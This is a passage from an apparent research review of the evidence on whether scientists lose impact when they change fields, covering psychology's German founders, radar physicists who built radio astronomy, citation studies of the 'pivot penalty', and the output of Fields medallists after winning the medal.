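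A study of psychology's origins took names from five histories of the discipline and traced who had taught whom. It left out philosophers who did no experiments and researchers who still considered themselves physiologists or psychiatrists. It counted a man as a founder if he had not studied under a psychologist but his own students became psychologists. Of the 32 Germans on the list, five qualified: Wilhelm Wundt, Franz Brentano, G. E. Müller, Carl Stumpf and Hermann Ebbinghaus. Most of the early British and American psychologists had learned from these men or their students.

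Ben-David and Collins explained the founding by what they called *role hybridisation*:

1. A scientist's home field becomes crowded, so she moves to one with better career prospects.
2. The new field has lower standing than the old one, and she doesn't want to lose the status she had.
3. She therefore applies the methods of her old field to the subject matter of the new one, which sets her apart from her new colleagues.
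4. If enough people do the same and train students, a new kind of job comes into being.

Few people would have moved if the new field had offered no better prospects. If it had ranked higher than the old one, newcomers would have had more reason to adopt its ways than to change them. Combining ideas from two fields was not enough to start a lasting discipline, as thinkers since Descartes had approached the mind through physiology without starting one.

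German physiology had become crowded in the way the theory requires. Universities created 15 chairs in the subject between 1850 and 1864, and filled them with men of similar age who stayed for decades. From 1873 to 1910 physiology gained only two more chairs, while philosophy gained eight. Ben-David and Collins also compared how many people who qualified as university lecturers, a respected but badly paid rank, got no further:

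| Decade of qualifying | Remained lecturers, medical subjects | Remained lecturers, philosophical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| 1860s | 24.2% | 19.3% |
| 1870s | 24.0% | 13.8% |
| 1880s | 30.2% | 20.1% |
| 1890s | 42.3% | 25.3% |

These figures cover medicine as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to physiology. Philosophy had meanwhile lost much of its prestige, partly because of attacks led by the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz.

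Wundt's career fits the theory closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*, he earned a doctorate in medicine in 1856, at 24, and was Helmholtz's assistant from 1858 to 1865. He spent 17 years as a lecturer in physiology. When Helmholtz left Heidelberg in 1871, the university did not choose Wundt to replace him. In 1874 he took a chair in philosophy at Zürich, and a year later he moved to a better one at Leipzig, helped by the success of his book on physiological psychology. He brought a physiologist's experiments on the senses and the nervous system but had no philosophical use for them, and Ben-David and Collins think he had to invent one to justify his new position.

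Wundt was in his early forties and had a long research record, so he is a reasonable example of an established scientist who switched fields. But he left physiology after failing to get a chair, whereas the most eminent scientists usually have good posts and less reason to leave.

He was also the only one of the five founders who came from physiology; the other four had trained in philosophy. Ben-David and Collins allow for this, since ambitious insiders can win recognition by borrowing methods from a more prestigious field. But it means that the method spread mostly through people who had not come from physiology. A field may gain a great deal from a technique even if very few of the people using it have switched fields.

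In 1850 the physicist Gustav Fechner began looking for mathematical laws of perception, and his work brought experiments into a subject that had belonged to philosophers. He influenced some of the founders but left no school, so Ben-David and Collins class him as a forerunner. That would be harsh as a judgement on his research, because he had a good method and used it well. Their definition of a founder also almost guarantees that institutions will look decisive, since a scientist without a suitable university post rarely has students.

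Ben-David and Collins base their theory on one country where the discipline took off and three where, by their account, it did not begin independently. Even in Germany, Wundt's laboratory did not make experimental psychology an independent discipline within the universities. Ben-David and Collins accept that nobody can predict which scientists in a crowded field will innovate after moving. Their theory concerns where new disciplines arise much more than how well the average switcher performs.

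### Radar physicists and radio astronomy

The sociologist Michael Mulkay wrote about scientists' moves between research areas in *Conceptual Displacement and Migration in Science* (1974). He and David Edge wrote *Astronomy Transformed* (1976), about the emergence of radio astronomy in Britain. Most of the people who built that field were physicists and engineers who had worked on radar during the Second World War.

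Astronomers had left the study of radio waves from the Galaxy open to scientists from other fields. According to a history of the subject by the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department, Karl Jansky of Bell Telephone Laboratories discovered the waves in 1933, and Grote Reber confirmed the discovery a few years later. Few professional astronomers took notice. Reber went on to map the Galaxy with a home-made radio telescope, but Longair reports in *Tuning in to the cosmos* that the map also aroused little interest among professional astronomers.

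Martin Ryle, who later led the Cambridge radio astronomers, joined the Cavendish in 1939 to study the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, and moved to radar research in 1940. J. A. Ratcliffe, who had supervised him in both places, wanted to rebuild the Cavendish's ionospheric research after the war. The radio astronomer F. G. Smith recalls that Ratcliffe brought Ryle back and encouraged him to work on the recently discovered radio emission from the Sun. Ryle therefore had a job, a senior supporter and a research problem before he had any standing in astronomy. Bernard Lovell, another radar scientist, founded a group at Manchester. Researchers could also get surplus military radio equipment.

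An early Cambridge experiment shows how well the radar scientists' skills suited the problem. In 1946 Ryle and his colleague Vonberg, with Smith's help, measured the width of the radio-emitting region above a very large sunspot. A telescope's ability to separate two nearby points depends on its width divided by the wavelength it receives, and radio waves are far longer than light waves. The Sun is about half a degree across, so at a wavelength of 1.5 metres, a single dish would need to be roughly 170 metres wide to tell one edge from the other.

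Ryle and Vonberg avoided this difficulty with an interferometer, which combines the signals from two separate aerials. Waves from a small source reach the two aerials at slightly different times, and this delay changes as the source crosses the sky, so the signals alternately reinforce and cancel each other. A wide source blurs this pattern, and measuring the blurring at different aerial spacings gives the source's width. Two small aerials 170 metres apart can pick out about as much detail as the giant dish. The principle came from optics, but making it work at radio wavelengths took skill with aerials and receivers, which radar scientists had and most astronomers did not.

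Joe Pawsey's group in Australia knew even less astronomy at the start. None had a background in the subject, and apart from Pawsey, most had no postgraduate degree. They still made major discoveries and helped develop the interferometers and other instruments that radio astronomers used for decades.

These cases are strong evidence that people can do excellent work in a field without first learning most of what its insiders know, but weaker evidence about senior scientists. Ryle was in his twenties in 1946 and had spent most of his short career on radar, so he had little earlier work to abandon and several decades to learn astronomy. He and his Cambridge colleague Antony Hewish shared a Nobel Prize in 1974, long after they had stopped being newcomers.

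How far the radar scientists left their expertise behind is also debatable. They changed subject but went on building receivers and aerials. Someone who believes that expertise does not transfer between fields could say that they succeeded because they remained radio specialists. On the conditional view, this is the ideal kind of move, in which the topic changes but the hard part of the work stays the same. A topologist who entered biology to do laboratory experiments would not have this advantage.

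### Whether fast-moving fields favour newcomers

In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) found evidence against the idea, which radio astronomy might suggest, that newcomers should look for fast-changing fields, where insiders' knowledge soon goes out of date. Like Agrawal and colleagues, they used the influx of Soviet mathematics, which sped up some subfields more than others for reasons unrelated to what Western researchers were doing.

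The main sample contained 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians, each with at least four papers in pure mathematics between 1980 and 1989. Teodoridis and colleagues scored how widely each one had published across 33 subfields. If *s*₁ is the share of a person's papers in the first subfield, *s*₂ the share in the second, and so on, the score is:

diversification = 1 − √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₃₃²)

A mathematician who had published in only one subfield scored 0 and counted as a specialist. The top tenth, with scores above 0.29, counted as generalists. A mathematician who split ten papers evenly between two subfields would score 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.29, so a generalist in this study could have worked in two or three areas of pure mathematics.

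Teodoridis and colleagues classed mathematicians as working in fast-moving areas if their earlier papers were concentrated in the subfields where Soviet researchers had contributed most. They compared each group's output before and after 1989, counting each paper as one plus its later citations. The table, calculated from their estimates, sets the change for generalists in slow-moving areas at 100 and scales the other groups' changes accordingly.

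| | Slow-moving areas | Fast-moving areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Specialists fell behind generalists by 22 percent in slow-moving areas but pulled ahead by about 43 percent in fast-moving ones. The pattern was similar for papers in the top 5 percent by citations, and when Teodoridis and colleagues matched specialists with generalists who had similar earlier records. It also held among mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs is unlikely to explain it.

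They argue that specialists could understand the new results sooner and see which gaps in their own subject those results would fill. In slow-moving areas, specialists had already tried many of the promising combinations of familiar ideas, so ideas from other subjects were worth more. Collaboration may have widened the gap between specialists and generalists. In fast-moving areas, specialists gained collaborators relative to generalists, which suggests that other mathematicians also found the specialists' knowledge more useful.

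This is evidence against the claim that fast-moving fields favour newcomers. A newcomer knows less about a field than a generalist who has already published in it, and would presumably find it even harder to keep up. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study compares generalists with specialists already working in the same field, all of them experienced mathematicians. A switcher who brings a powerful method from outside might do better than a generalist without one.

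A fast-moving field is also not necessarily young. The Soviet results extended subjects that Western specialists had studied for years, so those specialists had a foundation to build on. Hardly anyone had such a foundation in radio astronomy in 1946. Teodoridis and colleagues also make no claim about scientific revolutions, in which new discoveries overturn what specialists know instead of adding to it.

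The view that results depend on the field and the method is therefore more plausible if the fields said to favour newcomers are those with few specialists yet, or whose specialists have run out of ideas, rather than all fast-changing fields. Even then, it is easy to defend after the fact, because anyone can say that a successful switcher's method suited the field and that an unsuccessful one's did not. In a fair test, researchers would rate the age of the field, the fit of the method and the support available before they knew how the switcher had done.

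### Where the three views disagree

The table gives what each view predicts for an eminent scientist who enters a new field.

| Question | Ability carries over | Expertise stays where it was earned | Results depend on the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the switch itself lower her impact? | Only while she learns the basics | Yes, and more so the further she moves | Yes in a mature field that her method doesn't suit, but little where the match is good |
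| Does her skill transfer? | Yes, even to distant subjects | Only to problems close to her old ones | Her technique does, where problems have the right form |
| Does her age matter? | Little, as long as her ability lasts | Yes, because retraining takes years that she may not have | Less when her method fits, because she has less to learn |
| Are the famous successes typical? | Yes, among outstanding scientists | No, they are rare exceptions | Only of moves made under similar conditions |
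| Can insiders make up for what she doesn't know? | Yes, because she mainly lacks facts | Only partly, because she also lacks judgement about the field | Yes, if they can point her to problems that suit her method |

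## How far the impact of research falls when its author changes topic

Hill and colleagues found that papers published from 1970 to 2015 had less impact the further their authors had moved from their earlier work, as would be expected if expertise doesn't transfer well between topics. They grouped 25.8 million papers by the size of this move, or "pivot", averaged across co-authors. Hit papers made up 7.4 percent of the group with the smallest pivots and 2.2 percent of the group with the largest, compared with 5 percent of all papers.

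These figures don't show that changing topic causes the fall in impact, since weaker scientists might change topic more often. Some other citation studies seem to find that changing topic helps.

### The size of the pivot penalty

The gap appears on other measures too:

| Measure | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Hit papers | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | 30% above | 55% below |
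| Average citation rank in the field and year | 58th percentile | 36th percentile |
| Preprints that a journal published within five years | Nearly all | About two-thirds |

Large pivots are also less likely to produce highly cited papers, so occasional great successes don't appear to make up for their low average impact. Hill and colleagues compared the tenth of papers with the smallest pivots to the tenth with the largest. The small-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely to pass citation thresholds ranging from the top 10 percent to the top 0.1 percent, and the gap was wider at the higher thresholds.

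The preprint figures suggest that the main results understate how far impact falls, because they leave out papers that never reached a journal. Hill and colleagues write that including these papers would cut the hit rate for the largest pivots by about two-thirds, but their formula implies a cut of one-third, from 2.2 to about 1.5 percent.

Impact fell as pivot size grew in 93.5 percent of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in 91 percent of patent classes. The ten fields where it did not fall contain only 0.18 percent of the papers. The clearest exception is visual arts and crafts, where researchers publish many books and a measure based on journals may not work well. The three largest exceptions are branches of computing, where conference proceedings distort pivot size.

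The penalty for changing topic grew over time in 88 percent of fields, as Jones's burden of knowledge theory would predict. The Unjournal's evaluator raises another possible explanation, that journals' preferences have changed.

Hill and colleagues also used the general trend to estimate the penalty for changing field. Papers that enter a new broad field have an average pivot size of 0.7, against 0.5 for papers that don't. In recent years, a gap of that size has gone with a hit rate about 2 percentage points lower, a relative drop of roughly 40 percent. Hill and colleagues did not follow a group of people who changed fields.

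Some of the gap comes from differences between the people who make large and small pivots. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers by the same author. Among papers from 2005 to 2010 by authors who had published repeatedly in the same field and journal, the hit rate was 7.5 percentage points lower for the largest possible pivot than for the smallest when they compared all authors together, and 4.1 points lower when they compared papers by the same author. In a broader sample of papers from 2010, the figures were 7.8 and 5.3 points. So about a third to nearly half of the gap reflects who pivots, and the rest remains when talent is held constant.

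### The penalty for experienced researchers

The penalty was about 1.6 percent steeper for each additional year of career age. Hill and colleagues call this small, but a difference of 30 years makes the penalty roughly 50 percent steeper. The table shows the hit rates that their estimates imply. These rates come from a straight-line model of papers from 2010, so they differ somewhat from the averages above.

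| Career age | Pivot size of 0 | Pivot size of 1 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10.2% | 3.8% | 6.4 |
| 30 years | 13.3% | 3.7% | 9.6 |

Experienced researchers have an advantage of about 3 percentage points over less experienced ones on familiar topics, but it disappears at the largest pivot size. Their impact therefore falls further when they change topic. This counts against the view that a senior scientist's judgement carries over to any subject, although career age measures experience rather than outstanding ability.

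Hill and colleagues got a different result in a second test, which compared papers by the same author and included only authors who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. The hit rate fell by 5.0 points for authors one to three years into their careers, 3.7 points for those at four to nine years, and 3.1 points for those at ten years or more. The margins of error are too wide for us to be sure that the penalty shrinks with experience, but the results give no firm reason to think that changing topic hurts senior scientists more than equally productive junior ones.

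### Whether the move causes the loss

Even among papers by the same author, something else may cause both a large pivot and a drop in impact. A biologist might put her best ideas into her main research and contribute to an unfamiliar subject only as a favour to a colleague. Or she might change topic because she has run out of good ideas, in which case her papers would have got worse anyway.

To get around this, Hill and colleagues studied the effects of retractions. A retraction gives researchers who were building on the paper a reason to change topic that has little to do with their own abilities. The study covered 13,455 retracted papers and 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction. It left out the retracted papers' own authors, whose reputations might have suffered directly. It compared the citing researchers with 162,793 others who had similar publication records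 and had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

After the retractions, the affected researchers' average pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. If the extra movement caused the whole fall, dividing one by the other gives the effect of pivot size:

−0.004 / 0.025 = −0.16

The estimate from unrounded figures is −0.164. Taken literally, this means that going from a pivot size of 0 to 1 would lower the hit rate by about 16 percentage points. That is two to four times the 4-to-8-point fall in the ordinary comparisons, and more than twice the hit rate of the papers with the smallest pivots.

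The calculation assumes that a retraction lowers a researcher's impact only by making her change topic. It could easily do so in other ways. She might have to abandon a nearly finished project that relied on the false result, or lose a grant. If other scientists leave the subject, fewer people remain to cite her, even if she stays. The calculation would include all these losses in the effect of changing topic.

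A retraction might also reduce citations to a researcher's earlier papers, which would make her earlier record look worse and hide some of the later decline. To address this, Hill and colleagues counted only citations from the first two years after publication, and the estimated effect was larger. But this doesn't account for the other ways a retraction could harm later work.

A smaller study of the same kind shows how badly the assumption can fail. Hill and colleagues examined 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited psychology papers that failed to replicate in a 2015 project, which tried to repeat 100 experiments. The researchers' pivot size rose by 0.014 and their hit rate fell by 0.015. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that the largest possible pivot would lower the hit rate by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so chance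 may explain part of this result, but the failed replications probably also harmed these researchers in ways unrelated to moving.

People who have to move may also fare worse than those who choose to. Someone who chooses to move can wait until she has a good idea for the new subject, while someone whose topic has collapsed may have to take whatever is available. If so, the retraction estimate would overstate the fall in impact for an eminent scientist who moves by choice.

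The retractions also caused only small changes of topic. A change of 0.025 is an eighth of the gap between papers that enter a new broad field and papers that don't. The design gives reasonable evidence that changing topic lowers impact somewhat, but it can't be used to estimate how much a mathematician would lose by becoming a biologist.

### The rush to study COVID-19

The pandemic drew scientists to a new subject rather than pushing them out of an old one. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020. In more than four-fifths of fields, scientists who published on COVID-19 had, on average, longer careers and higher previous impact than their colleagues.

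Because the COVID-19 papers were too recent for citations to mean much, Hill and colleagues judged each one by its journal, using the share of the journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits. Papers with larger pivots tended to appear in less successful journals. The penalty remained substantial after accounting for the authors' previous impact and career age, whether the paper had funding, team size and the number of new co-authors.

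The pattern was less consistent for COVID-19 papers, however. Larger pivots went with weaker journals in 60 percent of fields, compared with 90 percent for other papers from the same year. Some fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so chance may explain part of the difference. Another possible explanation is that newcomers lose less when a subject is so new that it has few experts. That would support the idea that young fields are easier to enter, but virologists and epidemiologists already knew a lot that was relevant to COVID-19.

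Hill and colleagues give three examples of authors who wrote on the subject:

| Earlier research | COVID-19 paper | Pivot size |
|---|---|---|
| Coronaviruses and influenza in animals | Isolating the virus with a particular type of cell | 0.18 |
| Vaccines and immune responses to HIV and influenza | Whether a vaccine candidate would match circulating variants | 0.51 |
| Statistical models of urban crime, and viral processes on networks | The difficulty of forecasting the spread of the virus | 0.95 |

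The third author's pivot size is close to the maximum, yet the work seems to have relied on familiar skills. One of the earlier crime papers concerned self-exciting processes, in which each event makes further events more likely, and infections spread in much the same way. A crime modeller who took up laboratory virology would have nearly the same pivot size. The penalty is therefore an average over moves that suit the newcomer's method and moves that don't, and it doesn't rule out good results for the first kind.

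These papers also came out within a year of the virus's discovery, so their authors had little time to learn the subject. A scientist who plans a permanent move can spend much longer preparing.

### How much depends on readers and reviewers

A newcomer's paper may have little impact because it is worse, or because people in the new field don't know its author. The difference matters to a university deciding whether to hire a switcher, because a good paper that nobody reads could still become useful if someone drew attention to it.

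Hill and colleagues tried to measure the role of reputation by comparing papers by the same author in the same journal. The readers should be roughly the same, so they should know the author about equally well. The hit rate fell by 3.1 percentage points from the smallest pivots to the largest, compared with 4.1 points for the same author's papers across all journals. Reputation and audience might therefore account for about 26 percent of the penalty.

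That figure could be wrong in either direction. A journal rejects papers below its standard, so the papers it publishes vary less in quality than all those an author writes. Comparing only published papers hides some real differences in quality and makes reputation look more important than it is. But biologists and physicists read different articles in the same general science journal, so a physicist's biology paper there may still reach people who have never heard of her. In that case, reputation matters more than the test suggests.

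The penalty seems to depend more on the material being new to the author than on its being new to science. Papers with large pivots tend to cite combinations of journals that are rare across science, and fewer of the conventional combinations that usually accompany high impact, which could put readers off. But when Hill and colleagues controlled for novelty and conventionality, the penalty barely changed, falling from 10.1 to 9.8 percentage points.

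Reviewers don't appear to be uniformly hostile to work that crosses disciplines. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* reports only modest links between how interdisciplinary a paper was and how journals and reviewers treated it. These links were positive or negative depending on whether the paper mixed disciplines in its topic or in the knowledge it drew on. Journals that describe themselves as interdisciplinary gave better evaluations to both kinds of paper. Prejudice in peer review is therefore unlikely to explain most of the penalty for changing topic, although a paper's interdisciplinarity doesn't show whether its author is new to the field.

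Slow recognition is another possible explanation for the penalty, and The Unjournal's evaluator listed the timing of rewards among the concerns about an earlier version of the study. But Hill and colleagues found similar penalties when they counted citations over two, five and ten years. If newcomers' papers mainly needed time, the gap should have narrowed over the longer periods. A few papers do go unrecognized for decades, but such papers would have to be common among large pivots to change the overall result.

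Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that *Nature*, which published the study, responded with an editorial arguing that science should encourage and reward people who explore new fields. Such rewards would correct an injustice if good work by newcomers goes unread. But if newcomers write weaker papers because they know less, the rewards would produce more weak papers unless they also paid for time to learn.

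### Why other studies reach different conclusions

Studies that compare scientists' careers rather than single papers have produced conflicting results. Zeng and colleagues found that the more often physicists switched topics, the fewer citations per paper they received at every career stage. But those who switched frequently late in their careers published more papers overall. In *Become a better you*, Yu, Szymanski and Jia studied more than 14,000 physicists and found that those whose topics had changed most also tended to gain most in citations per paper.

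In the current version of *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, Yang, Ke and colleagues argue that such studies disagree partly because some count how often a scientist changes topic, while others measure how different the new topic is from the old ones. Yang and colleagues used both measures on 25,245 physicists with at least ten papers each in the journals of the American Physical Society. *Exploration propensity* is the share of a scientist's papers that include an area missing from her previous five papers. *Exploration distance* is the average distance between a paper's topics and those of the previous five, where two topics are close if they tend to appear alongside the same other topics.

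Three invented careers show how much the choice of measure matters. The entries follow from the definitions.

| Career | Switching probability (Zeng and colleagues) | Pivot size (Hill and colleagues) | Change of direction (Yu and colleagues) | Exploration propensity (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between two familiar topics | High | Moderate, and never near 1 | Little or none | Low |
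| Makes one large move and stays | Low | Large at first, then small | Large | Low |
| Often moves to a neighbouring topic | High | Small to moderate | Grows as the steps add up | High |

When most people talk about an eminent scientist changing fields, they mean a second career. Zeng and colleagues' measure barely detects this kind of change. Yu and colleagues' measure captures it best because it compares a scientist's early topics with her later ones, so their positive result deserves to be taken seriously.

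There is good reason to doubt that changing topic caused the difference in impact. Yang and colleagues found that scientists whose past papers had been highly cited were less likely to enter a new area in their next paper, which could make frequent switchers look worse than they are. When Yang and colleagues compared physicists with similar early records, the negative link between exploring new areas and later citations almost vanished.

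The same tendency could explain the gains in *Become a better you*. If scientists with disappointing early papers are more likely to change direction, those who switch have more room to improve than those who stay. Some would have improved without switching, because early bad luck rarely lasts. Eminent scientists, by contrast, have records that are hard to match in any field.

After accounting for early success, Yang and colleagues found that physicists who had moved to new topics more often received more citations for their later papers, while those who had moved further from their previous work received fewer. They call people who move often but not far *conservative adventurers*, and only about 14 percent of the physicists were in this group. In the most favourable comparison, which used the first four years of a career to predict the rest, these physicists received 19 percent more citations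 per later paper than those who moved rarely but far. They received about 10 percent more per paper than all the other physicists taken together. Results for biomedicine and chemistry were similar.

This finding agrees with the pivot penalty that longer moves reduce impact more, but also suggests that scientists can benefit from variety if each move is short. A mathematician who leaves for biology after 30 years in one subject is much closer to the group that moved rarely but far, which did worst. Physicists also shifted towards this pattern as their careers went on, entering new areas less often but moving further from their previous topics.

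Yang and colleagues also looked at scientists who changed their habits after ten years. Those who went from rare, long moves to frequent, short ones received 34 percent more citations per paper than similar scientists who kept their old habits. Those who did the opposite received 26 percent fewer. Yang and colleagues don't claim that the new habits caused these differences. A scientist might start making short, frequent moves because a recent success has opened up several related problems. They also warn that their findings may not apply to winners of major prizes, whose choices of topic are often more radical.

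Yang (2025), a separate study that Yang and colleagues discuss, measured changes of topic by how little a new paper's references overlapped with those of earlier papers. Larger changes went with more disruptive, novel and interdisciplinary research, and possibly with fewer citations. The results for novelty and interdisciplinarity are not very surprising, because someone who brings old references into a new field will almost automatically cite an unusual mixture. The link with disruption is more interesting because it leaves open the possibility that switchers help a field in ways that their own citation counts don't measure.

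### Students who change discipline

Doctoral students have little expertise or reputation to lose. If the penalty came only from giving these up, students who change discipline should do about as well as those who don't. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, which first appeared in March 2026, examines this using 172,980 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023.

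In the current version, the average applicant from another discipline was 0.8 percentage points less likely to get a place than an applicant from the same discipline with similar grades, test scores, research experience and several other characteristics. That gap is roughly one-twentieth of the overall success rate of about 15 percent. An earlier version also looked at 4,861 people who had applied to more than one programme in the same year. Their chances were 1.7 percentage points lower when they applied outside their own discipline, so differences between applicants probably don't explain the whole penalty.

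A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of the disadvantage. Such a letter may reassure the admissions committee, but applicants who have one have probably already worked or studied in the field, so part of the improvement may come from that experience.

At any given point in their studies, enrolled students who had made an average-sized change of discipline were 10.7 percent less likely to graduate than comparable classmates who had also not yet finished. They may have dropped out more often, taken longer, or both. The study found no reliable evidence that they made up for this with more publications or citations, or with a few exceptional successes.

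Admissions committees may have admitted only the most promising students from other disciplines, in which case the penalty for a typical student would be larger. Alternatively, people who change discipline may be less attached to any one subject and more willing to leave. The publication results are also rough, because the researchers matched students to papers by name and assumed that those they could not find had published nothing.

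These students had no decades of judgement or network of colleagues to lose, so their slower progress suggests that lacking the new field's training is a disadvantage in itself. The penalty that Hill and colleagues found among researchers in the first three years of their careers suggests the same. An eminent scientist entering a new field lacks the same training but has far more research experience, and the study of students can't show how much that experience would help.

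### The years after the move

None of these studies follows people who change fields and stay for a decade. Pivot size mainly captures the period just after a move, so the figures from Hill and colleagues are consistent with impact either recovering later or staying low.

Suppose a scientist switches fields and publishes four papers a year in her new field for ten years. If the penalty lasts three years and then vanishes, her first 12 papers would have a hit rate of 2.2 percent and the other 28 a rate of 7.4 percent, for an average of 5.8 percent over the decade. She would have about a fifth fewer hits than if she had stayed at 7.4 percent throughout, but she would still do better than the average scientist. If the penalty never fades, all 40 papers would have a hit rate of 2.2 percent, and she would have 70 percent fewer hits than at 7.4 percent.

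Researchers could distinguish these cases by finding scientists whose references moved to a new field and stayed there. They would compare these scientists' papers from years four to ten after the move with papers by insiders and by similar scientists who never left the home field. They would also have to count the people who moved and then went back or stopped publishing, because leaving them out would make the survivors' results look typical of everyone who moved.

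## What prizewinning mathematicians and scientists did after changing topic

Prizewinners are few and well documented, so researchers can follow them for decades. They are also more like the people other fields want to recruit than the average author of a paper is. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) found that after winning the Fields Medal, mathematicians changed topic much more often and published less.

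### Medallists and contenders

The Fields Medal goes to two to four mathematicians under 40 every four years. People tend to win at a high point, so simply comparing winners before and after the medal would be misleading. Borjas and Doran therefore needed a comparison group of mathematicians who had done similar work by the same age but had not won.

The researchers drew a comparison group from the winners of six other mathematics prizes. They identified 86 winners born since 1920 who had not won the medal, and kept the 43 whose work from their years of eligibility had the highest citation rates. They compared these *contenders* with 47 medallists, using the last year each contender could have won in place of a medal year.

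The contenders are a reasonable control because luck played a large part in who won. Harish-Chandra lost in 1958, according to a colleague's memoir, because a committee member associated both him and René Thom with the same French school and refused to honour two of its members. Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won in 2002 if he had been born about three weeks later. The two groups also published at nearly the same rate when they were young:

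| Papers per year | Medallists | Contenders |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 20 to 39 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Ages 40 to 59 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

The mathematician Kollár, in *Is There a Curse of the Fields Medal?*, finds most of this design reasonable but objects to using the Abel and Wolf Prizes, two of the six prizes, to select the control group. Committees usually give these two to people well over 40, probably with their later work in mind, so contenders who stayed productive were more likely to enter the control group. Borjas and Doran had tested for this. Medallists published 1.4 fewer papers a year after the medal than the comparison predicted when the control group included Abel and Wolf winners, and 0.9 fewer when it didn't. The shortfall was also about one paper a year when the control group was instead made up of main speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians. So a loss of roughly one paper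 a year seems safe to accept.

The medallists' results worsened on other measures too:

| Measure | Change in medallists relative to contenders |
|---|---|
| Chance of publishing anything in a given year | −11.8 percentage points |
| Citations per paper | −11 |
| Chance that none of a year's papers is ever cited | +5.3 percentage points |
| New doctoral students per year | −0.13 |

Medallists also had fewer years in which their citations per paper put them in the top 0.5 percent of mathematicians. Borjas and Doran give the fall as 15.6 percentage points in their text but 7.5 in their results table. The lower figure is probably right, because the comparisons with congress speakers gave falls of 6.5 to 7.8 points.

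Part of the decline may come from gaps in the database. The American Mathematical Society, which supplied the data, counted only citations made since 2000 in a limited set of journals. If a medallist writes a paper on vision and hundreds of computer scientists cite it in their own journals, most of those citations may be missing. The data therefore probably understate the impact of medallists who left mathematics, and may omit some of their papers.

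### How much of the decline comes from changing topic

Borjas and Doran defined each mathematician's comfort zone as the two fields in which they had published most before the medal year, plus up to 15 closely related fields for each. Before the medal year, about 5 percent of papers by both medallists and contenders fell outside this zone. Afterwards, the share rose to about 25 percent for medallists and 10 percent for contenders.

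The starting figure is low partly because the same early papers were used to define the zone. But that applies to both groups, and when Borjas and Doran defined the zone from only the first three or five years of a career, the medal still raised the chance of leaving it by 13 to 16 percentage points.

Some of these moves may be trivial. "History and biography" is one of the database's 73 fields, so writing a colleague's obituary can count as a move to a new field. Editors presumably ask famous mathematicians to write obituaries more often than they ask others.

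Borjas and Doran attribute about half of the fall in output to changing topic. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. The medal raises the chance that a paper is outside the comfort zone by about 15 percentage points.
2. Both groups were publishing about four papers a year at the time of the medal, so a medallist writes 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 more unfamiliar papers a year.
3. The preparation spell, or gap since the previous paper, is about 0.2 years longer for an unfamiliar paper.
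4. The extra unfamiliar papers therefore use up 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years, or 12 percent of each year.
5. Output fell by 24 percent, so changing topic explains about half of the fall.

The result depends on the measure of output used in the last step. The 24 percent figure leaves out years in which a mathematician published nothing, and medallists had more such years. If the decline is instead measured as a fall of 1.4 papers from a starting rate of four, it is about 34 percent, and changing topic would explain only about a third of it.

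A bigger problem is that a long gap between papers doesn't necessarily mean the person spent it learning. The medallist Cédric Villani says that winners publish less because everyone wants them for juries, ceremonies and television. A medallist who spends a year giving speeches and then writes something outside her field will have a long preparation spell, but changing topic didn't cause it. Medallists may also take more time off, since the medal brings better job offers and more security. Public demands and time off would each lower their output even if they never changed topic.

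Higher standards are a less convincing explanation for the medallists' drop in output. If medallists published only work they considered worthy of a Fields Medal, they should write fewer but better papers. Kollár points out that their citations per paper also fell, which is especially surprising because other mathematicians have a reason to mention connections with a famous colleague's work.

Borjas and Doran measured the effect of winning a medal, not of changing fields. They didn't compare medallists who moved with those who stayed, or citations to papers in new fields with citations to papers in old ones. The decline could be concentrated among medallists who moved, or among those who stayed and had little left to add. Regression to the mean, the tendency of exceptional results to be followed by more ordinary ones, should have affected medallists and contenders about equally, because their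 early records were similar.

### Mathematicians who faced Soviet competition

Medallists moved when they had more freedom to choose. Borjas and Doran's other study, *Cognitive Mobility*, concerns American mathematicians who had a reason to leave their fields after the Soviet influx of the early 1990s. Borjas and Doran divided mathematics into two groups of fields. The ten in which Soviet mathematicians had published most, such as partial differential equations, were "Soviet-style", and the other 63 were "American-style". They assigned each American to a group by the field of their first paper and measured how long people took between papers:

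| Gap between consecutive papers | Average before 1992 (years) | Average after 1992 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Both papers in Soviet-style fields | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| From a Soviet-style paper to an American-style one | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| First American-style paper by someone who began in a Soviet-style field | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Both papers in American-style fields | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| From an American-style paper to a Soviet-style one | 1.2 | 1.3 |
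| First Soviet-style paper by someone who began in an American-style field | 2.2 | 3.4 |

Moving between the groups lengthened the gap between papers by only a few months on average, because many of the people who moved had already worked in both. The gap before a first move was much longer. Part of this difference arises because people who publish slowly have long gaps whatever their topic, so Borjas and Doran also compared gaps within the same person's career. In that comparison, a first move added about 0.8 years before the influx. After the influx, it added about 2.1 years for people leaving Soviet-style fields and 1.2 years for people entering them.

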